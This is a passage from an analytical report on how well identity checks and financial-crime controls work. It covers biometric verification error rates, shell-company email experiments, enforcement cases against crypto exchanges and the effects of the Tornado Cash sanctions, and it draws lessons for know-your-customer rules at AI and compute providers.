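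These error rates depend heavily on lighting. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine commercial systems on 634 paid volunteers, all of them genuine. The vendors had set their systems to flag 1 percent of genuine users. On average, the systems flagged 4 percent in office light with staff helping, 8 percent when volunteers took their own selfies with an app, and 14 percent in near darkness. The systems varied widely. One flagged nobody in office light but 66 percent of iPhone users in the dark, while another stayed at 2 percent or below throughout.

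Matching the selfie to the document is the most mature step. The DHS trial tested 16 systems with 1,632 volunteers, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Ten systems met all the minimum standards, and the best mistook one person for another less than once in 10,000 comparisons. But fraudsters can choose a stolen document whose owner resembles them. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that when DHS compared people from similar demographic groups, the median system's false matches rose elevenfold. Only seven of the 16 had acceptable error rates on this harder test.

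### Who gets wrongly rejected

An honest customer has to pass every step, so the errors add up. If a company combined the best published result for each step (3.15 percent wrongly rejected at the document check, 0.5 percent at the live-face check and 0.08 percent at the match), it would turn away about 3.7 percent of honest customers, assuming the errors were independent.

People at home do considerably worse. The US General Services Administration, which buys technology for federal agencies, had 3,991 people try five complete systems on their own phones. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) found that the best system wrongly rejected 10.5 percent, three others between 14 and 16 percent, and the fifth 53.1 percent. The participants weren't told whether they had passed, so they could not retake a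 blurry photo as a real customer might. On the other hand, the figures leave out people who gave up midway.

One of the systems also rejected Black participants and people with darker skin significantly more often than others, and another rejected Asian American and Pacific Islander participants significantly less often. The best system showed no significant differences by race, skin tone, age or sex. Bias therefore seems to depend on the vendor more than on the technology itself, which is a reason to choose a vendor carefully.

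### AI-made documents and faces

Most of these experiments used physical fakes, and the evidence is weakest for digital ones. NIST's test left out injection attacks, in which a fraudster feeds an image or video directly into the software in place of the camera's picture. Ngan and colleagues note that software on a personal device can't readily distinguish a virtual camera from a real one. Image and video generators have also improved greatly since NIST's test, so the programs' good results on printed photos are a poor guide to how they would handle a synthetic face today.

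Individual failures are easy to find. In February 2024, a reporter for 404 Media passed the identity check at OKX, a large exchange, with a picture of a fake ID from a site that charged $15 and advertised "neural networks". It is unclear how much the site relied on AI, and one success doesn't give a failure rate. That November, FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, warned that banks were reporting more suspected deepfakes, particularly in identity documents. Those reports don't give a failure rate either, because banks can report only the fakes they notice.

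### Researchers posing as customers

Good identity-checking software doesn't help if a business never runs the check. Starting in 2010, the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants who wanted a shell company, which has no real business and can hold assets for a hidden owner. They emailed firms that set up such companies and asked what identity documents they would need. Zimmerman's *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies* reports that they sent 7,456 emails to 3,771 firms. Of the firms' replies, 48 percent did not ask for proper identification and 22 percent asked for none.

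The team repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, after a decade of new rules on company ownership. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022) report in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* that offers without any identification rose from 8.7 to 10 percent of requests. More firms refused outright the second time, but among those still willing to sell, the share asking for no documents rose from about 30 to 40 percent. The list of firms had changed between the rounds, so this is weak evidence that checks got worse, but better evidence that they didn't improve much.

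If each request had a 10 percent chance of getting an offer without identification, a customer would need to send ten on average to get one. Someone who sent 22 would have a 90 percent chance of at least one such offer, if the replies were independent. A rule that most firms follow can therefore fail to stop someone who is willing to try many firms. The same applies to AI if a misuser who fails one provider's check can go to another that offers something similar.

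Untraceable companies were easier to get in rich countries than in tax havens, despite the havens' worse reputations. In the first round, getting one took more than 25 requests on average in a tax haven, but only about ten in the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. American firms usually ignored the emails, but 274 of their 660 replies offered a company without asking for identification. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) compared firms' behavior with the official grades that countries receive for their rules on beneficial owners, and found that the grades explained less than 4 percent of the variation.

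Firms also paid little attention to who was asking. In the international sample, one fictitious customer came from a country associated with terrorism and claimed to work for a charity in Saudi Arabia. Firms offered this customer service without identification in 5.4 percent of requests, compared with 8.7 percent for an innocuous customer. Much of that difference arose because fewer firms replied. Among firms that replied, the share asking for no identification fell only from 16 to 13 percent.

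Official registers of owners did not fill the gap, because many did not check the information people entered. Findley and colleagues found that the British register listed a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven". Britain began requiring directors and owners to verify their identities in November 2025.

Banks, which face stricter supervision, were not much more discerning. For *Banking bad?* (2024), Findley, Nielson and Sharman incorporated real shell companies with different risk profiles and asked banks around the world for accounts. The banks barely distinguished between high-risk and low-risk companies, and they were also insensitive to how much money the customer promised to bring. ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) adds that about a third of the replies asking for documents did not specify that these had to identify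 the beneficial owner, so a hired director's passport would have been enough. This is worrying for compute providers because their riskiest customers are companies.

The experiments measure how businesses respond by email to a first approach. They probably overstate how many would have completed a sale, because some of these firms and banks might have asked for a passport later.

No experiment on this scale seems to exist for cryptocurrency exchanges. Dressed as Borat and Taylor Swift, Rich Sanders, founder of the investigation firm CipherBlade, informally tested the identity checks at KuCoin and Huobi. Both exchanges failed, according to Brave New Coin's *Security expert says KuCoin and Huobi epically fail softball KYC test*. A test of two exchanges picked by one investigator can't show how common such failures were.

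### What a false identity costs

Prices also indicate how strong a check is, since a check that is hard to defeat should be expensive to defeat. The weakest common check is a code sent by text message, which shows only that somebody could receive messages at a phone number for a few minutes. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), published in *Science*, introduced the Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index, which covers what people pay to have someone else receive the code, across 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. The typical price in the index is around 50 cents, and Min (2025) reports that the lowest prices are about 8 cents.

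Accounts that have passed a document check cost far more. Privacy Affairs, a website that surveys criminal markets, found asking prices of roughly $300 to $810 for verified accounts at several exchanges in 2021. These prices are only a rough guide, because they are old and sellers of illegal goods often don't deliver. They suggest that requiring a document check instead of a text message raised the price of an account several hundredfold.

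How much a higher account price deters misuse depends on how many accounts the misuser needs and what each one is worth. A spammer who wants 1,000 accounts would pay about $500 at the typical text-message price and at least $300,000 at the 2021 exchange prices, which would probably end the business. The higher price would hardly affect a fraudster who needs one account to move $50,000. Identity checks are therefore much better at limiting bulk misuse than at stopping a single valuable act.

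### Renting a real person

Suppose a company has a perfect identity check. A stranger offers Maria $100 to open an account and hand over the password. Her passport is genuine, a live scan of her face matches the photo, and no database lists her. The company correctly concludes that she is Maria, but the stranger still gets the account, so better software can't fix this problem.

Worldcoin, an identity project now called World, had this problem even though it used a much stronger test than a selfie. It scans people's irises so that each person can have only one digital ID. Even a flawless scan can't stop people from selling their IDs, and in 2023 CoinDesk reported a black market in China where they cost as little as $30.

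The Americans who lent their identities to North Korean remote workers fit the same pattern. They charged more, but they also took far more legal risk than Maria would for one selfie.

A company can make renting more expensive by asking for a new selfie from time to time, particularly when an account appears on a different device in another country. If Maria wants $100 for each selfie, a monthly check means the stranger has to pay her $1,200 a year instead of $100 once, and has to keep in touch with her. Monthly checks also give the company 12 chances a year to wrongly reject each honest customer. Repeating the check only after a suspicious change avoids most of those wrongful rejections.

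### Why most rejected applicants are honest

Misusers are rare among the customers of most services, so even a small false rejection rate is a serious problem. Suppose 1,000,000 people apply to use a model and 100 of them intend serious misuse. The identity check stops 60 of them and wrongly rejects 2 percent of the other applicants, or 19,998 people. Of the 20,058 people rejected, only about one in 334 is a misuser.

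The table changes one assumption at a time. The last row assumes that the company checks only the riskiest tenth of applicants and that this tenth includes 80 of the misusers.

| Version of the example | Misusers stopped | Honest people rejected | Misusers among the rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 19,998 | 1 in 334 |
| The check stops every misuser | 100 | 19,998 | 1 in 201 |
| 10.5 percent wrongly rejected, as in the best GSA result | 60 | 104,990 | 1 in 1,751 |
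| 0.1 percent wrongly rejected | 60 | 1,000 | 1 in 18 |
| Check only the riskiest tenth | 48 | 1,998 | 1 in 43 |

Reducing wrongful rejections raises the odds that a rejected person is a misuser much more than catching every misuser does, which hardly changes them. Selective checks, like Anthropic's, also do well by this measure. In the example, the company fails to stop 12 of the 60 misusers it would otherwise have stopped, but spares 18,000 honest people. This result requires the company to identify the risky tenth, which the banks in the email experiment were bad at.

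A failed check is not, in any of these versions, good evidence that somebody is dangerous. If a company reported every failure to the police, or shared a blacklist of failed applicants with its competitors, almost everyone it accused would be innocent. A failed check is a reason to offer another way to verify, such as a video call with staff, and to look more closely only if something else is wrong.

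### Stolen identity files and ways to collect less

Honest users who pass an identity check also risk having their records stolen. In May 2025 Coinbase, the largest American exchange, disclosed that criminals had bribed overseas customer support workers to copy customers' records. The theft affected 69,461 people, and the records included images of government IDs, home addresses and account balances. The thieves wanted the data to pose as Coinbase and talk customers into sending them coins. They also demanded $20 million to keep quiet, which Coinbase refused to pay. Coinbase estimated the total cost of the theft at $180 million to $400 million.

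The support workers already had access, so no hacker had to defeat Coinbase's security. The risk remains when a specialist company holds the files. Discord, a chat service, said in October 2025 that an attack on an outside support contractor may have exposed ID photos of about 70,000 users, many of whom had sent them to prove their age.

One reply is data minimization, which means collecting as little as possible and deleting it quickly. In the General Services Administration's study, vendors had to delete participants' data within 24 hours. A company could do the same and keep only a note that the customer passed the check. Once a passport image is deleted, though, neither criminals nor the police can get it. Investigators could trace James Zhong and Roman Sterlingov because exchanges still had old records with their names. A company could compromise by deleting the images and keeping the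 name and document number, which are less useful to a thief and usually enough for an investigator.

Another reply is a credential that proves only one fact. A government or bank checks someone's identity once and gives them a digitally signed credential, which they keep on their phone. When a website has to check that they are over 18, the phone sends proof of this without their name or date of birth. This can be the same kind of zero-knowledge proof that Tornado Cash uses to hide which deposit belongs to whom. European Union countries must offer their citizens a digital wallet with this sort of selective disclosure by the end of 2026.

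*Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a credential that shows an account belongs to a real person. Each issuer gives a person only one credential, which produces a different pseudonym for every website. If a provider bans a pseudonym, that person can't return without a credential from another issuer. Providers can't track someone across websites by comparing pseudonyms. An AI company could use these credentials to limit bulk accounts and make bans harder to evade, without holding passport images that could be stolen.

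It wouldn't stop Maria from renting out her credential, although she would have only one to rent from each issuer. It also wouldn't give the police a name. If a government wants investigators to be able to identify a serious misuser later, the issuer has to keep a way to link each pseudonym to a person, and that link needs the same protection as the passport files it replaced.

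## What regulators found when they inspected exchanges

US regulators and prosecutors, who can demand companies' internal messages, found that several of the largest exchanges often ran no identity checks. For at least four years each, BitMEX, Binance, KuCoin and OKX let customers trade without proving who they were. Coinbase did collect identity documents, but by the end of 2021 it had more than 100,000 unreviewed alerts about suspicious transactions.

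| Exchange | Main period of failure | Scale | Penalty | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitMEX | About 2014 to 2020 | At least $209 million in dealings with darknet markets or mixers | $100 million civil (2021), $100 million criminal (2025) | Identity checks for all customers |
| Binance | July 2017 to August 2021; older accounts to May 2022 | Well over 100,000 unreported suspicious transactions | $4.3 billion (2023) | Checks for all, outside monitors, review of old transactions |
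| KuCoin | September 2017 to July 2023 | Billions of dollars in suspicious transactions | $297 million (2025) | Left the US for at least two years; two founders left management |
| OKX | 2017 to November 2022; older accounts to early 2023 | Over $5 billion in suspicious transactions | $504 million (2025) | Checks for all, outside consultant until February 2027 |
| Coinbase | 2018 to 2022 | Over 100,000 unreviewed alerts | $50 million, plus $50 million to spend on compliance (2023) | Outside monitor, new risk ratings |

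Most of these findings come from settlements, whose wording the company helps negotiate. Binance admitted the facts in its guilty plea but neither admitted nor denied the other findings in FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2023). The charges were also narrower than the conduct the settlements describe. Claims Journal's *OKX to Pay $500 Million After Guilty Plea for Crypto Crime* (2025) reports that OKX pleaded guilty to running an unlicensed money transmitting business, and that its side stressed the settlement contained no money-laundering charges. Still, much of the evidence is the companies' own messages, which are hard to explain away.

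Regulators tend to investigate exchanges they already suspect, so five cases can't show how common such failures were. But the failures affected much of the market, since Binance alone handled roughly 60 percent of ordinary trading on centralized exchanges in 2022.

### Exchanges that asked for nothing

BitMEX required only an email address from customers. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Global Cryptocurrency Exchange BitMEX Fined $100 Million For Violating Bank Secrecy Act*, its executives knew that they had to check identities if they served Americans, and that the company's nominal ban on US customers was easy to override. FinCEN found that BitMEX failed to report at least 588 suspicious transactions.

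Employees of KuCoin, which grew to more than 30 million customers, repeatedly told people on social media that identity checks were optional, sometimes in reply to customers who had just said they were in the United States. About 1.5 million of its registered users were in the United States, according to the prosecutors' announcement, *Kucoin Pleads Guilty To Unlicensed Money Transmission Charge*.

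When KuCoin made identity checks mandatory in August 2023, it exempted existing customers who only wanted to close their positions or withdraw. A criminal who already had money at the exchange could therefore withdraw it without giving a name, although an investigator tracing the coins would want a name at that point. Binance and OKX also gave older accounts extra time to complete the checks, about nine months in Binance's case.

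An AI company that introduces identity checks also has to decide whether to check existing customers. If it checks only new ones, people can use older accounts to avoid the checks, and account sellers can charge more for those accounts. The US export rule of November 2026 is stricter because it gives data centers already serving the restricted companies 90 days to get a license.

Requiring identity details does little if the exchange doesn't verify them. In April 2023, after OKX had begun requiring these details, an employee advised a prospective American customer to give the United Arab Emirates as their country and "random numbers for the ID number". Prosecutors say in *OKX Pleads Guilty To Violating U.S. Anti-Money Laundering Laws* that OKX did not verify the information at the time. A customer would therefore not have needed a fake ID like the $15 one that fooled OKX ten months later.

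### A withdrawal limit that customers could split

Binance's policy required identity checks only for customers who wanted to withdraw two bitcoin or more a day, an amount worth more than $130,000 at times. Anyone below that limit needed only an email address. By Binance's own count, it had four unchecked US users for every one it had checked.

BestMixer, the mixer that Dutch police wiretapped, was among those who took advantage of this. It moved over $40 million through several Binance accounts in thousands of transactions of between 1.9 and 2 bitcoin. The thieves who robbed the Zaif exchange in September 2018 did much the same with 1,451.7 bitcoin. At just under 2 bitcoin each, that takes about 730 transfers, which would take two years with one account but eight days with 100.

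In August 2018, a company that traced coins for Binance warned its chief compliance officer that a hacking group appeared to be splitting sums to stay under the limit. Binance kept the limit for three more years. After the Zaif theft, a senior manager recommended leaving the accounts open because this was "a type of standard money laundering".

A threshold for compute has the same weakness if it applies to each account separately. If a rule required identification from anyone who used more than 1,000 chip-hours a month, a customer who wanted 10,000 could avoid it by opening eleven accounts and using up to 950 on each. If opening an account took only a code sent by text message, the codes for all eleven would cost about $6 at typical prices. Egan and Heim expect splitting work across accounts to be awkward for large training runs, but this would not hinder someone running many small jobs or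 sending requests to a chatbot.

FinCEN faulted Binance for not training its staff to notice when one person opened several unchecked accounts. An AI provider can add up the usage of accounts that share a payment card, a device or an internet connection, but a customer who has given only an email address leaves few such links. The sure way to add up one person's usage is to identify everybody, which the threshold was supposed to avoid.

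### Staff who helped customers misstate their country

In 2019 Binance announced that it would block American customers, but then helped the most valuable ones stay. High-volume customers, whom it called VIPs, brought in between two thirds and three quarters of its trading revenue that year. In October 2020 a single American VIP accounted for 12 percent of all trading on the exchange.

Senior managers began with the 22 most active American VIPs. If a customer's documents showed a link to the United States, staff privately asked for new documents from an offshore company. If only the customer's internet address showed the link, staff hinted that the customer should disguise the address. When one large customer could not enter its director's American passport, an employee suggested choosing another country, such as the Cayman Islands, and uploading the same passport and selfie.

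In late 2020 a manager also had the country code for American users in the database changed from "U.S." to "UNKWN". The next monthly report no longer listed the United States and had a new "unknown" group of about the same size. An auditor could look for this pattern in any company's customer records.

Binance's written ownership rule shows how much these checks depend on definitions. Its 2022 procedure included an example of an offshore company with five equal owners, one of them American, which was acceptable because Americans owned less than half of it. One of Binance's largest trading customers failed even this lenient test because an American owned most of it, but Binance kept the customer by moving its account privileges to a newly registered company in the British Virgin Islands.

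Large compute customers, like Binance's VIPs, are few, profitable and hard to replace. The export rule depends on where a customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, and the company that collects this information loses the sale if the answer is China. A knowledge standard punishes a supplier who is caught deliberately avoiding the facts about a customer, but Binance's staff tried not to be caught. According to FinCEN, the chief executive told an employee to warn one customer about its American connection and not to "leave anything in writing."

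Regulators can reduce this problem by comparing the paperwork with records the sales team doesn't control. At Binance, some offshore customers connected from American addresses and had American staff designing their trading programs. For a compute provider, the equivalent records would show where a customer's engineers log in from and who pays the bills. The comparison would catch a carelessly run shell company, but probably not one whose owners had planned for it.

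### Alerts that nobody read

Coinbase is the most relevant case for an AI company that intends to follow the rules. It had licenses and a compliance department, and it asked customers for identification. But according to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Consent Order* (2023), Coinbase's files on retail customers often contained little more than a copy of a photo ID.

Coinbase's monitoring system flagged suspicious behavior, but the business grew faster than the staff reviewing the alerts. Sign-ups in May 2021 were 15 times their January 2020 level, and monthly transactions in November 2021 were 25 times their January 2020 level. Alerts went unreviewed, and more than 14,000 customers were waiting for the closer checks Coinbase gave risky accounts.

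A modest shortage of reviewers is enough to cause a large backlog. If a company receives 1,000 alerts a day and can review 900, it will have a backlog of 36,500 after a year, and each new alert will wait about 40 days. US exchanges generally have 30 days from detection to report suspicious activity. The New York regulator found that Coinbase had filed some reports more than six months after first learning of the activity.

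Coinbase hired over a thousand contractors and told the regulator in April 2022 that it had cleared the backlog. Three of the contracting firms had closed about 73,000 alerts between them. When an auditor checked a sample of their work, more than half of the sample failed. One firm failed on 96 percent of 186 sampled alerts of one type, so Coinbase reviewed about 11,000 of that firm's alerts again. It reviewed another 41,000 from a second firm, which had failed on 73 percent of a similar sample.

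Checking the customer's passport would not have prevented the most expensive incident the regulator describes. In the spring of 2021, somebody claiming to work for a company opened a Coinbase account in its name without its permission. Coinbase agreed to raise the account's daily withdrawal limit fiftyfold, although the account had never made a transaction. In one day, the fraudster took more than $150 million from the company's bank account, converted it into cryptocurrency and moved it off the exchange. Coinbase learned of the theft from the company's bank six days later. Investigators eventually recovered the money.

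Monitoring can also fail before it produces an alert. In November 2025 Ireland's central bank fined Coinbase's European arm about €21.5 million because faulty settings had left more than 30 million transactions, worth over €176 billion, without proper monitoring. Coinbase took almost three years to recheck them, and then filed 2,708 reports of suspicious activity.

AI companies could have larger backlogs of alerts, since a popular model handles far more requests than an exchange handles withdrawals. But a language model can now do much of the first reading, an option Coinbase didn't have in 2021. It can also close thousands of alerts quickly and wrongly, as the contractors did, so somebody still has to check a sample. A rule for AI providers could require them to publish how long alerts wait and how often a second reviewer disagrees with the first. Either number would have revealed the problem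 at Coinbase, even though its identity checks would have looked adequate on a checklist.

### Customers hidden behind other customers

Binance let some brokers open an unlimited number of sub-accounts for their own clients, who traded on Binance without registering there. Until the end of 2021, Binance did not require these brokers even to state that they checked their clients' identities. In November 2022 it still had about 100 such brokers. FinCEN examined roughly half and found that 22 appeared to have no restrictions on American users. One Russian broker asked new clients only for an email address, more than a year after Binance itself had stopped letting new users register that way.

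Other exchanges also operated inside Binance through ordinary accounts and sub-accounts. Suex, a Russian exchange that the US Treasury later sanctioned for handling ransomware payments, used several accounts that Binance had never checked. Garantex, another Russian exchange, made nearly 100,000 transfers to or from Binance between March 2019 and 2022. Binance reported nothing suspicious about Garantex in that time, though over $100 million of Garantex's transactions potentially involved criminals.

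The brokers also let customers avoid Binance's improved checks. One trading firm with American affiliates had already changed its registration three times. It then became the client of a broker, which explained that the firm "wouldn't have to KYC with the exchange". Until early 2024, OKX had a similar arrangement with what it called non-disclosure brokers.

For AI, this is probably the hardest gap to close, because app developers and cloud companies routinely resell access to models and chips. Egan and Heim's scheme would make large compute customers name anyone they sublet to. Binance's experience suggests that a list of names, or a signed promise to check them, isn't enough. When Binance finally began evaluating its brokers' controls in 2022, it removed many of the brokers.

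### Penalties, profits and pardons

KuCoin earned at least $184.5 million in fees from American users and paid penalties of about $297.4 million. A company that saw less than a 62 percent chance of such a penalty could therefore have expected to profit from breaking the law. For Binance, which made over $1.6 billion in profit from US users and paid $4.3 billion, the threshold was about 37 percent. Both calculations leave out legal bills, the cost of the outside monitors and, for KuCoin, running costs.

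They also leave out the benefit of growing quickly. FinCEN concluded that skipping checks had helped Binance become the largest exchange, with about five times the daily volume of its nearest competitor. Binance paid to settle the case but kept that position.

Some Binance staff understood that the company was putting business ahead of compliance. One compliance employee joked that it should put up a banner telling people who found it hard to launder drug money to "come to Binance we got cake for you", according to the IRS's *Binance and CEO plead guilty to federal charges in $4 billion resolution* (2023). The chief compliance officer told staff that the chief executive's policy was not to report suspicious transactions, according to a Treasury statement republished by the IRS. Binance filed no such reports with FinCEN in the six years the order covers.

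The threat of punishment for executives has since weakened. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, pleaded guilty and served four months in prison, but President Trump pardoned him in October 2025 (Weiss, 2025). In March 2025, Trump had also pardoned three of BitMEX's founders, an employee and the company that owned the exchange, about ten weeks after a judge fined that company $100 million. A former US pardon attorney told The Intercept (2025) that, as far as they knew, no president had ever before granted a full pardon to a corporation.

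Small companies pose a different problem, because they may be unable to pay a large fine. In December 2025 Paxful, a marketplace where people traded cryptocurrency directly with one another, pleaded guilty to three conspiracy charges. One concerned its anti-laundering program, according to Mayer Brown's *Virtual Currency Exchange Pleads Guilty to Criminal Charges Related to Anti-Money Laundering* (2025). The Justice Department calculated an appropriate criminal penalty of $112.5 million but settled for $4 million because it thought Paxful could pay no more. A fine would be even less effective against a two-person company that resells access to AI models.

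### The international standard

The United States could punish these exchanges, most of which were nominally based elsewhere, because they served Americans. Other exchanges are accountable mainly to the country where they are registered. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the standard those countries are supposed to follow. It cannot make law, but it grades countries and publishes lists of those with serious weaknesses, which can make international banking harder for them.

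Since 2019 the FATF has expected countries to license or register cryptocurrency businesses and supervise them. The businesses must identify their customers, keep records for at least five years and report suspicious transactions. The travel rule also requires them to send identity data along with any payment to another company.

Suppose Ana sends $5,000 in bitcoin from her exchange to Ben's account at another. Ana's exchange sends Ben's exchange a private message with both names and account details, plus an identifying detail about Ana, such as her address or national ID number. Ana's exchange has already verified her identity, and Ben's exchange checks that the name it receives for Ben matches its own customer. Each exchange can then check the other's customer against sanctions lists. None of this information appears on the blockchain. Countries may relax the requirements for transfers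 under $1,000. If Ben keeps his coins in a private wallet, there is no second company to receive the message.

The travel rule also fails if Ben's exchange is in a country that hasn't adopted it. By April 2025, the FATF had rated 40 of 138 countries and territories "largely compliant" with its cryptocurrency standard, up from 32 a year earlier. Of the 117 that answered its survey and allowed cryptocurrency businesses, 85 had passed a travel rule law. But in the previous year's survey, only 17 of the 65 with such a law had taken any supervisory or enforcement action under it.

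AI has no equivalent of the FATF or the travel rule. The closest match to the travel rule would be a requirement that resellers pass each customer's verified identity, or a pseudonym that an authority could trace, to the company running the model. That would address the gap Binance's brokers exploited, but judging by the FATF's figures, it would probably take many years to work across borders. Six years after the FATF's standard came out, more than two thirds of the countries the FATF had assessed still fell short of it.

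### Weak exchanges as gateways

In *Blockchain Analysis of the Bitcoin Market* (2021), the economists Igor Makarov and Antoinette Schoar examined how such gaps affect exchanges that follow the rules. They grouped addresses into clusters, removed payments people made to themselves, and traced the remaining money between exchanges, mixers, darknet markets and other services. About three quarters of the remaining volume involved exchanges or similar businesses. Illegal trade, scams and gambling together made up less than 3 percent.

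Makarov and Schoar found that illicit money entered the regulated system through exchanges with weak identity checks. A drug seller can deposit coins at a weak exchange, which pools them with other customers' coins. The seller can then withdraw different coins to a strict exchange, which sees a payment from a large business with mostly honest customers. If the strict exchange refused all such payments, it would cut off the honest customers too, and the seller could still get around the refusal by sending the coins through a private address first. Makarov and Schoar concluded that strict exchanges could hardly keep tainted money out without severe limits on who may send coins to whom.

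The estimate of the illegal share is a minimum because it depends on which addresses investigators had already labeled. The finding about gateways is more reliable, and Binance's dealings with Suex and Garantex fit it well.

A gap in AI rules could do more damage than a gap in exchange rules. A launderer who uses an exchange with weak identity checks usually still has to move the money into a bank or a stricter exchange to spend it, which gives that institution another chance to ask questions. Someone who gets working malicious code from an AI provider with no identity check can use it at once.

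### What exchanges hold and hand over now

The exchanges can reasonably argue that these findings describe the past. All five now ask customers for identification. Binance reported spending $213 million on compliance in 2023, up from $158 million the year before. It has also removed Monero and several similar coins that it could not trace.

Police get more information from the exchanges as a result. Coinbase received 1,914 requests from law enforcement and other agencies in the first half of 2020 and 13,079 in the year to September 2023, more than three times the earlier rate. The number fell to 10,707 the following year. Binance says it answered more than 58,000 requests in 2023. In 2019 it had set up a procedure for hinting to VIP customers that they were under investigation, and until at least August 2021 it had tried to make US agents promise to cover its legal costs before it would hand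 over records.

FinCEN's order credits Binance for working with police on ransomware, child abuse material and terrorist financing, even though it filed none of the suspicious activity reports it was required to file. Those reports can alert police to accounts they have never heard of, whereas such cooperation depends on police already knowing which account to ask about.

The growth in requests is good evidence that investigators find exchange records useful. It is weaker evidence that the identity checks work, because cryptocurrency crime and the number of customers also grew, and the exchanges don't publish how many requests led to the right person. An AI company's transparency report could easily have the same gap unless it also counted how often the person named on the account was the actual user.

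## Changes in illicit flows after sanctions, takedowns and identity rules

Sanctions, police seizures and identity checks can reduce crime or move it to services they don't reach. The best test so far is Tornado Cash, a mixer that runs as a program on Ethereum, because the US government sanctioned it in August 2022 and lifted the sanctions in March 2025. Deposits fell by more than 70 percent while the sanctions were in force, but Tornado Cash was still the main way hackers laundered the money from 47 of 60 large Ethereum thefts.

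### How far the use of Tornado Cash fell

On August 8, 2022, the U.S. Treasury (2022) prohibited Americans, and anyone in the United States, from dealing with Tornado Cash without a license. The Treasury could not switch the program off, because nobody controls it. But the main websites for using it went offline, and some exchanges blocked payments connected to it, according to *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024). Many relayers, who submit customers' withdrawals for a fee, also stopped working. *Tornado Cash is coming back?*, a study by the data vendor Bitquery of every Ethereum deposit up to August 2026, found that seven of the ten largest relayers never returned.

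The sanctions therefore worked through people and companies with something to lose. Similarly, a government couldn't recall the copies of an AI model that anyone can download, but it could put pressure on the websites and cloud companies that make the model easy to use.

Brownworth and colleagues counted an average of about 1,184 deposits a week before the sanctions and 307 a week from then to the end of 2023, a fall of 74 percent. In *Evasion Under Blockchain Sanctions*, Liu, Ryan and colleagues (2026) compared the whole sanctions period with a period of almost equal length before it. Deposits fell 71 percent, from 3.49 million to 1.01 million ether. Because these totals are in ether, a fall in its price can't be mistaken for a fall in use.

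Other studies found larger falls because they compared the weeks just before and after the sanctions. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) found that activity fell by more than 90 percent within a month on each of three blockchains. Spring 2022 had been the busiest quarter until then, so using it as the baseline exaggerates the change.

These comparisons hold the program constant, since its code never changed, but they don't control for the market. Cryptocurrency prices were already falling in 2022, and the exchange FTX collapsed that November. The slump can't easily explain why most deposits stopped within weeks of the announcement, but it may have helped keep them low. Brownworth and colleagues note that even perfectly effective sanctions would not have reduced use to zero, because many foreigners could lawfully continue using the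 program.

Wu and Bear (2026), in *Crypto privacy after sanctions*, calculated that average daily transactions across all Ethereum privacy protocols were 48 percent lower during the Tornado Cash sanctions than before, and concluded that legal uncertainty had deterred users from the entire sector. The 48 percent figure can't establish this, because it includes Tornado Cash itself. If Tornado Cash and its newer version, Tornado Nova, had made up half of all transactions beforehand and fallen by 90 percent, they would account for 45 of the 48 percentage points, and use of the other protocols would have fallen by only 6 percent. Some of the remaining decline may also be due to Aztec, which had a third of the market in early 2022 and closed its service in March 2023.

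### Who left and who stayed

Wu and Bear, of the University of Cambridge, concluded that legitimate users left while criminals adapted. Two of the figures they cite come from other studies and support this conclusion less than they appear to.

The first estimate is that about 70 percent of Tornado Cash's volume before the sanctions was not illicit. Wu and Bear attribute it to a study by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. *Tornado Cash and Blockchain Privacy* (Nadler and Schär, 2023), an article in that bank's journal, only repeated tracing companies' estimate that almost 30 percent of deposits came from illicit activity, citing Chainalysis. The remaining 70 percent includes any criminal money that the tracing companies had not recognized, so it is closer to a maximum for the legitimate share than an estimate of it.

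The illicit share of the money Tornado Cash received also depends heavily on the dates measured. Chainalysis put it at 34 percent in the two months before the sanctions, according to CryptoSlate's *Sanctions caused cybercriminals to lose $15M in potential revenue in 2 months*. Nearly all of that was stolen money, and about two thirds of the stolen money came from one theft from a service called Harmony Bridge. That theft therefore supplied about 22 percent of everything Tornado Cash received in those months.

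The second figure is that attackers still used Tornado Cash in 78 percent of Ethereum-related incidents. The data behind it, from Liu and colleagues, stop on March 21, 2025, the day the sanctions ended, though Wu and Bear describe the figure as running to mid-2025. Liu and colleagues began with 80 attacks that each caused losses of over $100,000. Victims got their money back in nine, and attackers kept the coins without laundering them in 11. In 47 of the other 60, the attackers laundered mainly through Tornado Cash. That is 78 percent of the laundering cases but 59 percent of all the attacks.

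The 78 percent has no matching figure from before the sanctions, so we can't tell from it how much attackers' behavior changed. The nearest baseline is for the first half of 2022, when 74.6 percent of funds stolen on Ethereum went to Tornado Cash, according to findings by the security company SlowMist that FXStreet (2022) reports. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because SlowMist counted money and Liu and colleagues counted attacks, but there is no sign in them that large-scale thieves left Tornado Cash.

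A few such thieves can supply much of the money. On each of the three biggest days for deposits during the sanctions, a single hacker accounted for 77 to 99.5 percent of the total.

The deposit totals still allow a rough estimate of the limits on how much illicit use fell. If 30 percent of the 3.49 million ether deposited before the sanctions was illicit, that was about 1.05 million ether, slightly more than the 1.01 million deposited in total during the sanctions. Nobody has measured the illicit share during the sanctions, so the table shows the implied fall for a range of possible shares.

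| Assumed illicit share during the sanctions | Change in illicit deposits | Change in other deposits |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (unchanged) | −71% | −71% |
| 50% | −52% | −79% |
| 75% | −28% | −90% |
| 100% | −4% | −100% |

On these figures, many more lawful users than criminals could have left while illicit use still fell by a quarter or a half. The Bitcoin Policy Institute, an advocacy group, also concludes that lawful and illicit use both fell sharply and that lawful use fell more.

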